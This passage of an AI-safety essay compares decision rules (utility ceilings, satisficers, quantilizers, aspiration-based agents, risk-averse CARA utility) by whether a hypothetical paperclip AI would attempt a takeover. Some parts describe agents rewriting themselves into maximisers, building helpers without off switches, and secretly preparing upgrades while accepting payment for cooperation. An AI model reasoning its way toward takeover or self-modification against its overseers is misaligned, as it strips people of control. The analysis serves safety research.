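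To assign a 5% chance to having such influence despite a penalty of 10³⁰, the machine would need observations that are more than 10²⁸ times as likely if it has that influence as if it does not. But if there is even a 10⁻¹² chance that faulty sensors would produce the same observations, those observations can't raise the odds by more than a factor of 10¹². The machine could watch itself gain control of one country after another and still consider its influence an illusion. Yudkowsky made a similar criticism of Hanson's proposal, that it penalises claims that are probable enough to take seriously.

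The argument for the penalty also applies better to people than to paperclips, because it relies on counting those who might have been in the decisive position, and paperclips don't make decisions. A machine that could create 10³⁰ paperclips therefore has no obvious reason to apply a penalty of that size.

Yudkowsky considered a different penalty, on hypotheses that would take a vast amount of computation to simulate. He called it a hack and doubted that it was true. For example, it would favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation to simulate than real galaxies.

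### Putting a ceiling on utility

A bounded utility function limits how much any outcome can count without changing the probabilities. Utility with constant absolute risk aversion, for instance, is a bounded function of wealth. Whether an upper bound prevents a takeover attempt depends on how far it is above the value of the safe option. In the next table, the safe option is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and a successful takeover is worth the upper bound.

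| Ceiling | 5% chance | One in a million | 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Safe option | Safe option | Safe option |
| 1,000 | Attempt | Safe option | Safe option |
| 10⁹ | Attempt | Attempt | Safe option |
| 10²⁵ | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |

Whether bounding a utility function changes the machine's choice depends on how low the bound is. A ceiling of 10²⁵ keeps expected utilities finite, so de Blanc's theorem no longer applies, but the machine still accepts the 10⁻²⁰ gamble. With a ceiling of 1,000, it rejects such gambles but still attempts a takeover at the commenter's 5% chance of success. To prevent an attempt at 5%, the ceiling must be below 20 times the value of the safe option.

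Bounded utility avoids both the sure loss from the lock and the problem of splitting outcomes, since the machine still maximises expected utility in the ordinary way. But it has the drawbacks of timidity. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a coin toss gives either 10¹⁰ years of happy life or an hour of misery. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already very close to the upper bound, raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years wouldn't make up for one extra second of misery if the toss is lost.

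A ceiling on utility can also make an agent's choice depend on things it cannot affect. Suppose the paperclip machine values each paperclip in the universe equally up to 1,000 and gains nothing from any more. It can make 100 for certain or attempt a takeover that would reach the ceiling if it succeeded. If there are no other paperclips, the attempt is worthwhile only with at least a 10% chance of success. If a galaxy it will never reach already holds 800, the safe option brings the total to 900 and a successful takeover adds only 100 more than that, so it needs a 50% chance. A machine with a 20% chance of success would therefore have to work out how many paperclips that galaxy holds before it could decide. Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious objection when the payoffs are happy lives. This dependence seems easier to accept for an artificial goal, and a designer could avoid it by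 having the machine count only the paperclips it makes itself.

A small probability can still decide a choice. If the same machine is 99.9% sure that the distant galaxy already holds 1,000 paperclips, its work makes a difference only if the galaxy is empty, which has a probability of 0.1%. It will therefore prefer a plan that makes one paperclip if the galaxy is empty to a plan that makes 100 if the galaxy already holds 1,000.

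Uncertainty about the goal can undo a ceiling on utility. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent handles uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility across the theories it finds possible, any credence in a reckless theory makes the agent reckless. Suppose the machine assigns 99% probability to its designers having intended a ceiling of 1,000 and 1% to their having intended none. If it measures both on the same scale, the 10⁻²⁰ attempt is worth about 0.01 × 10¹⁰, or 100 million, so it goes ahead. The ceiling has to be part of the function the machine maximises, not just its best guess about what that function should be.

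### Remote chances of vast loss

Besides its remote chance of a vast gain, a takeover attempt might have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of causing a loss of 10³⁰, for instance by provoking some unknown power that destroys paperclips across the universe. If the two chances are exactly equal, they cancel, and the machine can decide by comparing more likely outcomes.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued that opposite possibilities cancel out in Pascal's mugging. One wrote that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause endless suffering in some outer world, but that there is no more reason to expect this than the opposite. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the mugger is more likely to carry out the threat if the victim refuses than if the victim pays. A third doubted that this applies to someone with such an obvious motive to lie.

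It isn't enough for the two chances to be nearly equal. If the chance of the vast loss is 1% higher than the chance of the vast gain, the difference is worth −10⁸. Suppose the attempt also has a 5% chance of an ordinary takeover worth a million, which adds 50,000. This 50,000 would determine the choice only if the two remote chances differed by less than about five parts in a million. Yudkowsky expected an AI's choices in such cases to depend almost entirely on these tiny differences. Nobody knows how to estimate them, and DiGiovanni's argument in section 4 gives little reason to expect them to be zero.

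The safe option of leaving humans in charge may also carry a 10⁻²⁰ risk of some vast loss. An agent with unbounded utility might therefore attempt a takeover to avoid a disaster, or refuse a nearly certain takeover because it might cause one. A cutoff removes these remote possibilities from both options, as does an influence penalty if it also covers harm.

A ceiling alone makes things worse. If utility can't rise above 1,000 but has no lower limit, the 5% chance of takeover adds at most 50 to expected utility, while a 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing 10³⁰ lowers it by 10 billion. The machine would then choose almost entirely by which option made such a loss less likely. Its utility also needs a floor. With a floor of −1,000, the 10⁻²⁰ chance changes the value of an attempt by only 10⁻¹⁷, so the 5% chance of takeover decides the choice. Beckstead and Thomas find floors even harder to defend than ceilings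 in ethics, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a great deal of it. A designer choosing a utility function for a machine that makes paperclips has no such reason to leave out the floor.

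## How satisficers differ from maximisers

A machine whose utility has a ceiling is only one kind of satisficer. The LessWrong commenter claimed that a maximiser, unlike a satisficer, would try to take over the world. Whether that is true depends on which kind of satisficer the commenter meant.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people and animals choose when they can't work out what is best. In a 1956 paper, he imagined an animal that has to find food before it starves. It can see only a short distance, so it can't compare every route, but any route that gets it fed in time will do. The animal explores until it finds one and then stops looking.

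Simon's animal has a standard for what is good enough and a way of searching that determines what it finds first. Formal definitions in AI safety usually keep the standard but leave out the search. They also have to specify what must be good enough, because an agent rarely knows exactly what an option will lead to.

### Three agents with the same target

Let *U* be the number of paperclips an option produces and *t* the target.

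- An expected-utility satisficer accepts any option for which *E*[*U*] is at least *t*.
- A capped maximiser chooses the option with the highest *E*[min(*U*, *t*)], so paperclips beyond the target add nothing.
- A target-chance maximiser chooses the option with the highest probability that *U* is at least *t*.

A comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a LessWrong post by the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, describes a gamble that shows how much these agents differ. The target is 9 paperclips, and the gamble offers a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none. The table compares the gamble with other options.

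| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most 9 | Chance of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 90% chance of 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% chance of 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The expected-utility satisficer accepts the gamble because the gamble's expected utility is 10, but it would also accept the sure 9. The capped maximiser and the target-chance maximiser both prefer the sure 9. Satisficing on expected utility therefore does not protect against the tiny probabilities discussed in the previous section. If every option has infinite expected utility, as can happen under de Blanc's theorem, every option meets the satisficer's target.

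If the sure 9 is not available and the choice is between 8 for certain and the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble, the other two agents disagree as well. The capped maximiser takes the 8. The target-chance maximiser takes the gamble, because 8 paperclips are worth no more to it than none. The expected-utility satisficer also takes the gamble, because it is the only option that meets the target.

Two of these agents are expected-utility maximisers with unusual utility functions. The capped maximiser's utility stops rising at 9, and the target-chance maximiser's utility is 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't. Only the expected-utility satisficer follows a different rule, which doesn't specify which option the agent takes when several are good enough, or what it does when none is.

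### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong's post is about the expected-utility satisficer. He argued that if such an agent can modify itself, it has a very easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. If *A* is the agent that exists afterwards, then

$$E\big[U\mid A\text{ maximises }U\big]\;\ge\;E\big[U\mid A\text{ satisfices }U\big]$$

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. A satisficer can therefore hand any plan it has to a maximiser and expect to do at least as well. If the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple, rewriting itself as a maximiser is the easier way to reach its target. Armstrong concluded that, without very well-designed safeguards, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. He made an exception for cases where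 other agents penalise maximisers.

The inequality lets an agent value one kind of upgrade without testing the successor or predicting what it will do. But it assumes that the rewrite uses no resources and that the successor keeps the same goal. It also shows only that a maximiser would do *at least* as well, which gives an agent that is content with good enough no reason to change.

The commenter BruceyB gave a case in which the satisficer does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns them down, she gets 10.

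Sally knows that if she wins the toss as a satisficer, she will take the 9 because it meets her target. Her expected total is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser, she would turn down the 9 and get 10, so her expected total would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. That meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

BruceyB assumes that Sally takes the first acceptable offer, as Simon's animal would. If she instead chose at random between 9 and 10, her expected total would be 8.75, which is still too low. But the example depends on its exact numbers. A 1% risk that the rewrite would leave her with nothing would lower the maximiser's expected total to 8.91, leaving her no way to reach her target. With a target of 8.5, she would have no reason to rewrite herself.

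### Objections to Armstrong's argument

Sally doesn't have to become a maximiser if she can choose a whole plan in advance. Before the toss, she could decide to turn down the 9, and then do so. An agent that uses updateless decision theory, which section 3 mentioned, always chooses this way. Armstrong agreed but concluded that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser already. Another commenter replied that this is true only when only one plan is good enough. When several plans meet the target, the satisficer can still choose among them in its own way.

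The argument also depends on how a satisficer is defined. If Sally were a capped maximiser, 10 paperclips would be worth no more to her than 9, and her expected utility would be 8.5 with or without the rewrite. In the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble, a capped maximiser has a strong reason not to become an ordinary maximiser, which would turn down the sure 9 for the gamble. By the capped maximiser's standards, that change would reduce its expected utility from 9 to almost nothing.

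One critic in the thread therefore wanted the target to be part of the utility function, and argued that Armstrong had left it outside, where the agent would treat it as an unnecessary restriction. Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximiser, and that the remaining disagreement was only about words. He was right about the label, but agents that share it can behave very differently, as the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble shows.

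Other commenters asked why a satisfied agent would change. An expected-utility satisficer that already expects to reach its target can stay as it is, but it can also become a maximiser, since that would meet the target too. Someone replied that a satisficer that was always content to stay as it was would never get anything done. "Want" in the post's title is therefore too strong as a general claim. The definition always permits a satisficer to become a maximiser if the rewrite is safe and reaches the target, but it requires the change only in cases like Sally's.

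A possible fix is to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the target later on, but a commenter pointed out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the target. It would then receive no new information that could lower its expectation.

### Agents with an upper limit as well as a target

Armstrong returned to the question in April 2017 with *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, which describes an agent that does have a reason not to become a maximiser. This "doubly bounded satisficer" tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. Becoming a maximiser might push its expected utility above the upper limit, and becoming a minimiser might push it below the lower one.

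A second post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, explains why the upper limit matters. More expected utility is never a problem for an ordinary satisficer, so maximising is always compatible with satisficing, but this is no longer true when there is an upper limit.

His example has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance will remove one of them, and the agent will choose between the other two. It wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. Before it knows which action will go, it can decide what to choose from each pair, which gives it eight possible plans. Only two of them work:

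| Plan | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan that works | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The other plan that works | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always take the most | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Always take the least | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

In the first plan, the agent chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. These choices are intransitive, so no expected-utility maximiser with a strict ranking of the three actions would make them. The agent could also choose at random from each pair. Or it could wait to see which action is no longer available, then take 5 whenever it can and toss a coin between 0 and 10.

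This shows that some agents have no general reason to become maximisers, but not that they are good designs. In the comments, Armstrong told one reader that the design is highly unstable and will usually modify itself into something else very fast. Such an agent may also avoid information. If learning what the actions were worth would lead its successor to choose the wrong average, the agent might erase that knowledge so that the successor chooses at random.

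More seriously, an upper limit on *expected* utility doesn't rule out extreme plans. Suppose the paperclip machine must keep its expected output between 90 and 110. It could make 100 paperclips for certain. It could also attempt a takeover with a probability of 0.2% and otherwise do nothing. If a takeover attempt has a 5% chance of bringing a million paperclips, its expected output is 50,000, so the expected output of the whole plan is 0.002 × 50,000 = 100. Both plans therefore meet the machine's goal. Armstrong acknowledged this failure himself, describing it as a mixture of an extreme plan and an inefficient one.

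### How a small target can lead to a large plan

The capped maximiser avoids such mixtures because it gains almost nothing from a small chance of a huge output. However, it still maximises, so after it has probably reached its target it can keep trying to make sure. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of having made its 9 paperclips and would otherwise have none. If controlling more resources would raise that chance to 99.999%, its expected utility would rise by about 0.009 from 8.991. A maximiser will take even a gain this small if nothing else is at stake.

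A commenter raised this danger about the 2017 agents, using the same percentages. Armstrong replied that those agents could seize resources but don't have to, because a small chance of failure only lowers an expected utility that may already be within the limits. A capped maximiser, by contrast, has to take any improvement it can find.

As with the nearly certain paperclip in section 5, such a small gain justifies an attempt only if success is almost certain or failure would leave the agent no worse off.

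A capped maximiser might also build an uncapped one as a tool. Suppose it has a 95% chance of making its 9 paperclips by its own work, but a helper that gathers resources and maximises paperclips would have a 99% chance of making at least 9. Its expected utility is 8.55 if it does the work itself and 8.91 if it builds the helper, so it builds the helper. Paperclips beyond the ninth don't change its utility, so it has no reason to include an off switch. One commenter on Armstrong's first post considered this the main problem with satisficers, since such a helper may carry on unsupervised after its maker is satisfied. Another noted that the helper could be dangerous without being a maximiser, for example if it were a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself.

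Designers could discourage this by penalising surplus paperclips. The helper would then be a bad way to reach the target, as long as the agent foresees the surplus and its utility function covers everything the helper does.

Another commenter suggested that a satisficer with a small target might avoid takeover, because takeover would provoke opposition and might fail, and would do better to make modest requests that people are likely to grant. This works well if people will grant them, but if they would rather switch the agent off, even a target of 9 paperclips could bring it into conflict with them.

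### Turner's result on satisficers and power

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) define a satisficer as an agent that chooses with equal probability among all the options whose expected utility reaches a target. They count how often it would choose options that need power, across every possible rearrangement of its utilities for the outcomes.

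In the simplest example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the target is 3. If death has a utility of 0, both fruits are good enough and Pac-Man always survives. If death has a utility of 5 or 10, death and one of the fruits are good enough, and he survives half the time.

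| Utility of death | Arrangements | Satisficer survives | Maximiser survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Always | Always |
| 5 | 2 | Half the time | Always |
| 10 | 2 | Half the time | Never |

The satisficer favours survival in two of the six arrangements, is indifferent in four, and favours death in none. In their caption, Turner and Tadepalli give the share favouring survival as two-thirds for every type of agent they compare, but their own figures show only one-third for satisficers, with the rest tied. Averaged over the six arrangements, the satisficer and the maximiser both survive two-thirds of the time. The satisficer's lower standard doesn't change this average, because survival leads to two of the three outcomes and each outcome takes every place in the ranking equally often.

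In the general theorem, one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping outcomes turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If the options an AI can reach with power contain 1,000 copies of those it can reach without it, then for any utility function, at least 1,000 times as many arrangements make the satisficer favour power as make it favour the alternative. The same holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including one that always picks the worst option.

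Several assumptions limit what this means for takeover.

The theorem requires the more numerous options to be copies of the alternative. Suppose that going right offered Pac-Man only two lotteries, one with a 30% chance of the cherry and a 70% chance of the apple, and the other with the chances reversed. With a target of 7.5, the satisficer would choose death in four of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 8 and 0 to the three outcomes, even though death is only one of its three options. A takeover attempt with a 5% chance of success is also a lottery, so it is not a copy of a safe option with a certain result. The theorem applies more directly to an AI that can take power whenever it likes.

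The counting also gives every arrangement of utilities the same weight. Developers don't choose goals by shuffling utilities at random, and most of those arrangements would be useless to them. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned AI that seeks power over the world, and aren't concerning if an AI is aligned with human interests. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally that such theorems don't establish the kind of power-seeking that arguments for an AI catastrophe require.

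The random choice also matters. Simon's animal takes the first adequate route it finds, which is probably a nearby one. An AI that considered ordinary ways of making paperclips first, and stopped as soon as one was good enough, might never consider a takeover, however many takeover plans would also meet its target. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Turner accordingly lists satisficers "as I formalized them" among the designs his theorems cover. The result is a good reason not to assume that a low target makes an agent harmless, but it doesn't show that every satisficer is likely to seek power.

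### Quantilizers

A designer can replace the equal chances in Turner's definition with chances that favour ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a way to do this, which she called a quantilizer. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market. A maximiser with no other concerns would not care whether it accidentally caused a crash.

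A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, for example how likely human traders are to choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones up to some share α of the total probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. With α at 0.1, it picks from the top 10% of what people would do. With α at 1, it imitates them, and as α approaches 0, it comes close to maximising over every plan people might conceivably choose.

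No plan can become more than 1/α times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If *c* is any cost that is never negative, including one the designers never thought of, it follows that

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Suppose one in a million plans in the base distribution is a takeover attempt. A quantilizer with α = 0.01 will choose an attempt with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Unlike a ceiling on utility, this limit doesn't depend on how the agent values takeover.

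*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely to be safe, but an agent that selects as hard as it can might choose only from bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If the base distribution gave every possible plan an equal chance, Turner's theorem would cover a quantilizer too, because the plans that need power might be the most numerous.

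The bound also weakens with repetition. If an agent quantilizes ten actions separately with α at 0.1, a particular sequence of ten can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was. The agent has to choose whole plans at once to keep the original bound. Users can also weaken the bound by rerunning the quantilizer until it achieves something impressive. If each plan it picks has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so, and a tenth of the impressive plans are takeover attempts, the chance that the users end up with a takeover attempt is 10%, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a single run.

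A quantilizer gives up some performance in return for its bound. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), citing Taylor, discusses methods that make an AI optimise less strongly. It argues that they are unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because they restrict all of the agent's planning and not just the harmful part. It describes training an AI to plan only a short way ahead as more promising. This can prevent the AI from learning elaborate schemes with delayed rewards, without making it worse at short tasks.

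### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have developed AI agent designs that don't maximise a utility function. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* states the project's working assumption that people must not let a general AI aim to maximise any objective function over states of the world.

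A user can give a satisficer a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives the example of buying ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for at most one euro each. The agent tracks the numbers of oranges and apples and the cost separately. It aims for *expected* totals within the acceptable set and has no reason to push any of the three as high or as low as possible.

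The method is easiest to follow with one quantity. Suppose the paperclip machine should make an expected total of 100.

1. The machine works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from its present situation. The target must lie between them.
2. It picks an action freely. If that action would lead to an expected total of 120, the machine combines it with one that would lead to less, such as 60. Taking the first with a probability of two-thirds and the second with a probability of one-third gives an expected total of 100.
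3. After acting, it sets a new target for the situation it is now in. Suppose the action was equally likely to lead to a workshop where the machine can make between 0 and 100 paperclips or to one where it can make between 0 and 300. The overall range was 0 to 200, and a target of 100 was halfway along it. The machine therefore aims for 50 in the small workshop and 150 in the large one, which average 100.

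Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will fulfil any achievable aspiration if its model of the environment is correct. When the only requirement is a minimum, the agent starts out as a satisficer. But its later targets can have an upper limit below the maximum, so it avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

Many actions can fulfil the same aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. One is to stay close to a default behaviour, such as one learned from people. Another is to avoid situations in which the agent could make its surroundings very unpredictable, whether through a malfunction or deliberately. Dima and colleagues call this capacity the disordering potential and connect it loosely with power-seeking. They suggest using these measures to make some actions less likely than others, but advise against minimising any of them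 outright because that would bring back the problems of optimisation.

The tests so far concern how much computation the method needs. Dima and colleagues ran it in randomly generated environments with two possible actions and two possible results at each step. The number of rounds needed to prepare the agent appeared to grow in proportion to the number of quantities it had to track, which suggests that giving the agent several goals wouldn't make the method impractical. They also mention preliminary signs that an agent tracking a single quantity can learn the necessary values by trial and error. They did not test whether the safety criteria prevent harm, and their environments contained no people who could be disempowered.

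The guarantee covers only expected totals, so these agents share a weakness with Armstrong's 2017 designs. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a million paperclips has the same expected total as making exactly 100. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low, which would help a great deal here because the gamble has a standard deviation of about 10,000 paperclips, compared with 0 for making exactly 100. A user could also include a limit on the probability of takeover in the aspiration, but the agent's model would then have to recognise every form of takeover.

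### Which agents would attempt a takeover

To test the LessWrong commenter's claim, suppose again that a takeover attempt has a 5% chance of bringing a million paperclips and otherwise brings none. Each agent with a target aims for 100 paperclips. In one case its safe option makes 100 for certain, and in the other it makes only 50. The quantilizer uses α = 0.01 and a base distribution in which one plan in a million is a takeover attempt.

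| Agent | Safe option makes 100 | Safe option makes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Attempt | Attempt |
| Expected-utility satisficer | Either | Attempt |
| Target-chance maximiser | Safe option | Attempt |
| Capped maximiser | Safe option | Safe option |
| Agent that keeps its expected total between 90 and 110 | Safe option, or an attempt with a probability of up to 0.02% | Attempt with a probability of about 0.1% |
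| Quantilizer | Attempt with a probability of at most 0.01% | Attempt with a probability of at most 0.01% |

The commenter's contrast is clearest for the capped maximiser, which values a takeover attempt at only 5 and turns it down in both cases. But that agent is still an expected-utility maximiser, so it declines because of the shape of its utility function, not because it is willing to settle for less than the best. The expected-utility satisficer, which most literally accepts anything good enough, may attempt a takeover in the first case and must in the second.

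For the target-chance maximiser, the claim is true only while the safe option can reach the target. If operators cut the machine's supply of wire so that it could make only 99 paperclips, an agent that would not have attempted a takeover before would now attempt one at any chance of success. The same cut would barely affect the capped maximiser, which would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99%, because its safe option would still be worth 99.

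## Agents that are averse to risk in resources

The capped maximiser turned down a 5% chance of a million paperclips because paperclips beyond its target added no utility. An agent without a target can behave the same way if each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before and its total utility can never pass a ceiling.

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, June 2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value money, computing power and other resources in this way. The training is a safeguard in case an AI turns out misaligned, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. If such an AI is averse enough to risk, it will prefer a high chance of a small payment to a small chance of taking over, so people can pay it not to rebel.

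They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a utility function of the agent's wealth *w*:

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

Wealth here means what the agent owns plus the present value of the payments it expects, and *α* sets how averse to risk the agent is. With *α* at 0.01 and wealth in dollars, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $200 has 0.86, $400 has 0.98, and no amount has a utility above 1. This agent would rather have $100 for certain than a 60% chance of owning the universe. It still accepts good small bets, such as a 75% chance of $600 instead of a sure $100.

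Like the capped maximiser, this agent still maximises expected utility.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose an AI with *α* = 0.01 gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success. Success would bring it practically unlimited resources, with a utility of 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. People promise to pay it *x* dollars if it cooperates, but it is only 51% confident that they will. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5, and cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)). Cooperating is better once *x* exceeds $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough.

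More generally, if *p* is the AI's probability that a rebellion would succeed and *r* its probability that people would pay, the payment has to satisfy

$$x>\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{r}{r-p}\right)$$

The next table applies this formula and compares the result with what would be wanted by a risk-neutral AI, whose utility is proportional to its resources.

| Chance of takeover | Risk-averse AI, 51% trust in payment | Risk-averse AI, 90% trust | Risk-neutral AI, 51% trust |
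|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $6 | 10% of the universe |
| 40% | $153 | $59 | 78% of the universe |
| 50% | $393 | $81 | 98% of the universe |
| 60% | No payment is enough | $110 | No payment is enough |
| 95% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

Even a risk-neutral AI that fully trusted the promise would give up a 50% chance of takeover only in exchange for more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill point out that such an offer would be hard to believe, and that an AI given that much might soon be able to seize the rest.

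No payment can buy off either kind of AI if takeover is at least as likely as payment. If takeover is less likely than payment, risk aversion makes the price affordable. A present value of $394 comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, partly in case developers have misjudged the AI's risk aversion.

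A company may run thousands of copies of one AI. If each copy values money paid to any of them as much as money paid to itself, one payment of 10 cents a day is enough for all of them. If each cares only about its own pay, the company needs to pay each copy 10 cents a day. The proposal is to pay every copy, since a copy capable of rebelling would do far more than 10 cents' worth of work in a day.

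The formula uses only the AI's own probabilities. If its real chance of takeover is 5% but it believes the chance is 60%, and it believes there is a 51% chance it will be paid, it will rebel and probably fail. A risk-averse agent's poorly justified estimate of its own abilities can therefore do as much damage as a large prize does with a risk-neutral agent.

### When an upgrade makes takeover likely

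An upgrade can move an AI down the table by raising its chance of takeover. In section 5, upgrading first raised the AI's overall chance from 5% to 40%, even after allowing for a 20% risk of losing its goal or its opportunity. At 51% trust, this raises the price of its cooperation from $10 to $153. If the upgrade instead made a takeover attempt 90% likely to succeed, the overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. No payment would then be enough unless the AI's trust rose above 72%. At 90% trust, $161 would be enough.

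If an agent's utility has a ceiling, a small chance of vast resources has little appeal, but a near-certain chance can still attract it. A risk-averse agent gains almost nothing from an upgrade that increases the resources it would win, because success already brings it close to the ceiling, but it can gain a great deal from an upgrade that makes success more likely.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident of a successful takeover to take a deal, but they argue that weaker AIs will probably come first, including the same AI at an earlier stage of training. An AI at that stage has to consider that its training run might fail, monitors might be watching, and an apparent opportunity for takeover might be a test. Thornley and MacAskill would pay these weaker AIs to reveal any misalignment and to help make later systems safe.

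This reply depends on how quickly capability rises. If years pass between AIs becoming able to do useful safety research and becoming confident that they could take over, people have time to buy a lot of help from them. If one upgrade takes an AI from a 5% chance of takeover to a 95% chance, people may never be able to offer a deal at the right time. The AI could also accept payment while secretly preparing that upgrade, but it would have to weigh the risk of discovery, since it could lose both its pay and its chance of takeover.

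### How averse the agent should be

Raising *α* lowers the payment needed for the AI to cooperate, but an extremely risk-averse AI, though no threat to the world, will steal small sums when it is very likely to succeed. Suppose an AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With *α* at 0.01, stealing is worth 0.99 × 0.095 = 0.094, far less than the 0.5 it expects from cooperating. With *α* at 0.1, stealing is worth 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so it steals. The switch happens when *α* reaches about 0.07.

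Developers have more room for error if *α* turns out lower than intended. With *α* at 0.000001, the AI is close to risk-neutral about everyday sums and would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. The payment needed to outbid a 50% chance of takeover, again at 51% trust, is then $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day of work by a superintelligent AI would be worth much more than that. So *α* could be 10,000 times lower than intended, and developers could still afford the AI's cooperation.

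### Why constant absolute risk aversion

Economists more often describe people with constant *relative* risk aversion, whose attitude to a gamble depends on the share of their wealth at stake. Logarithmic utility is the best-known case. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100 would reject a coin flip that wins $100 or loses $60, but would accept it if they had $10,000. An AI like this would become bolder as its savings grew. Logarithmic utility also has no upper limit, so a large enough prize would tempt the AI however small the chance of success.

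The CARA agent with *α* = 0.01 refuses the coin flip at any level of wealth. At wealth *w*, its utility is *e*^(−*αw*) below its upper limit. Winning $100 multiplies that gap by 0.37 and losing $60 multiplies it by 1.82, so the coin flip multiplies the gap by 1.095 on average. The agent refuses because a larger gap means lower utility. The factor doesn't depend on *w*, so the agent's answer doesn't either. This also makes the right answer easy to check in training, since a developer doesn't need to know how much the AI already has or expects to receive.

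Rank-dependent utility theory instead represents caution by giving extra weight to an option's worse outcomes, without changing any utilities. One version squares the probability of doing better, so a 50% chance of takeover counts as 25%. This makes a gamble less attractive, but a large enough prize can compensate unless utility also has a ceiling. Unlike CARA, which satisfies all four axioms from section 1, the theory violates independence, which exposes the agent to trades that leave it worse off for certain.

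### Whether the agent would rewrite its own attitude

An agent that can modify itself could remove its own risk aversion, but by its present utility function this would usually be a bad upgrade. Suppose a takeover has a 5% chance of success, and people have offered the agent $100, which it thinks there is a 51% chance they will pay. Its utility for $100 is 0.63, so cooperating is worth 0.51 × 0.63 = 0.32. If the agent makes itself risk-neutral, its successor will attempt a takeover, which the present agent values at 0.05. Sally, the satisficer on the game show, had a reason to become a maximiser because her rule let her accept any option that was good enough. The CARA agent already maximises its expected utility, and if it changed its utility function, it would maximise something other than what it now values.

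That argument applies to any utility function, not only CARA. Thornley and MacAskill add that CARA agents can resist reasoning that might persuade other cautious agents to change. Some philosophers argue that an agent facing the same favourable gamble many times should take it every time, because the gains will almost certainly outweigh the losses. A similar argument applies to many copies of an agent that each face the gamble once.

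Neither argument works on the CARA agent. A hundred independent coin flips like the one above multiply the average gap between its utility and the ceiling by 1.095¹⁰⁰, or about 8,700, so the agent dislikes the whole series even more than a single flip. If it rejects each of several independent gambles, it also rejects them as a set.

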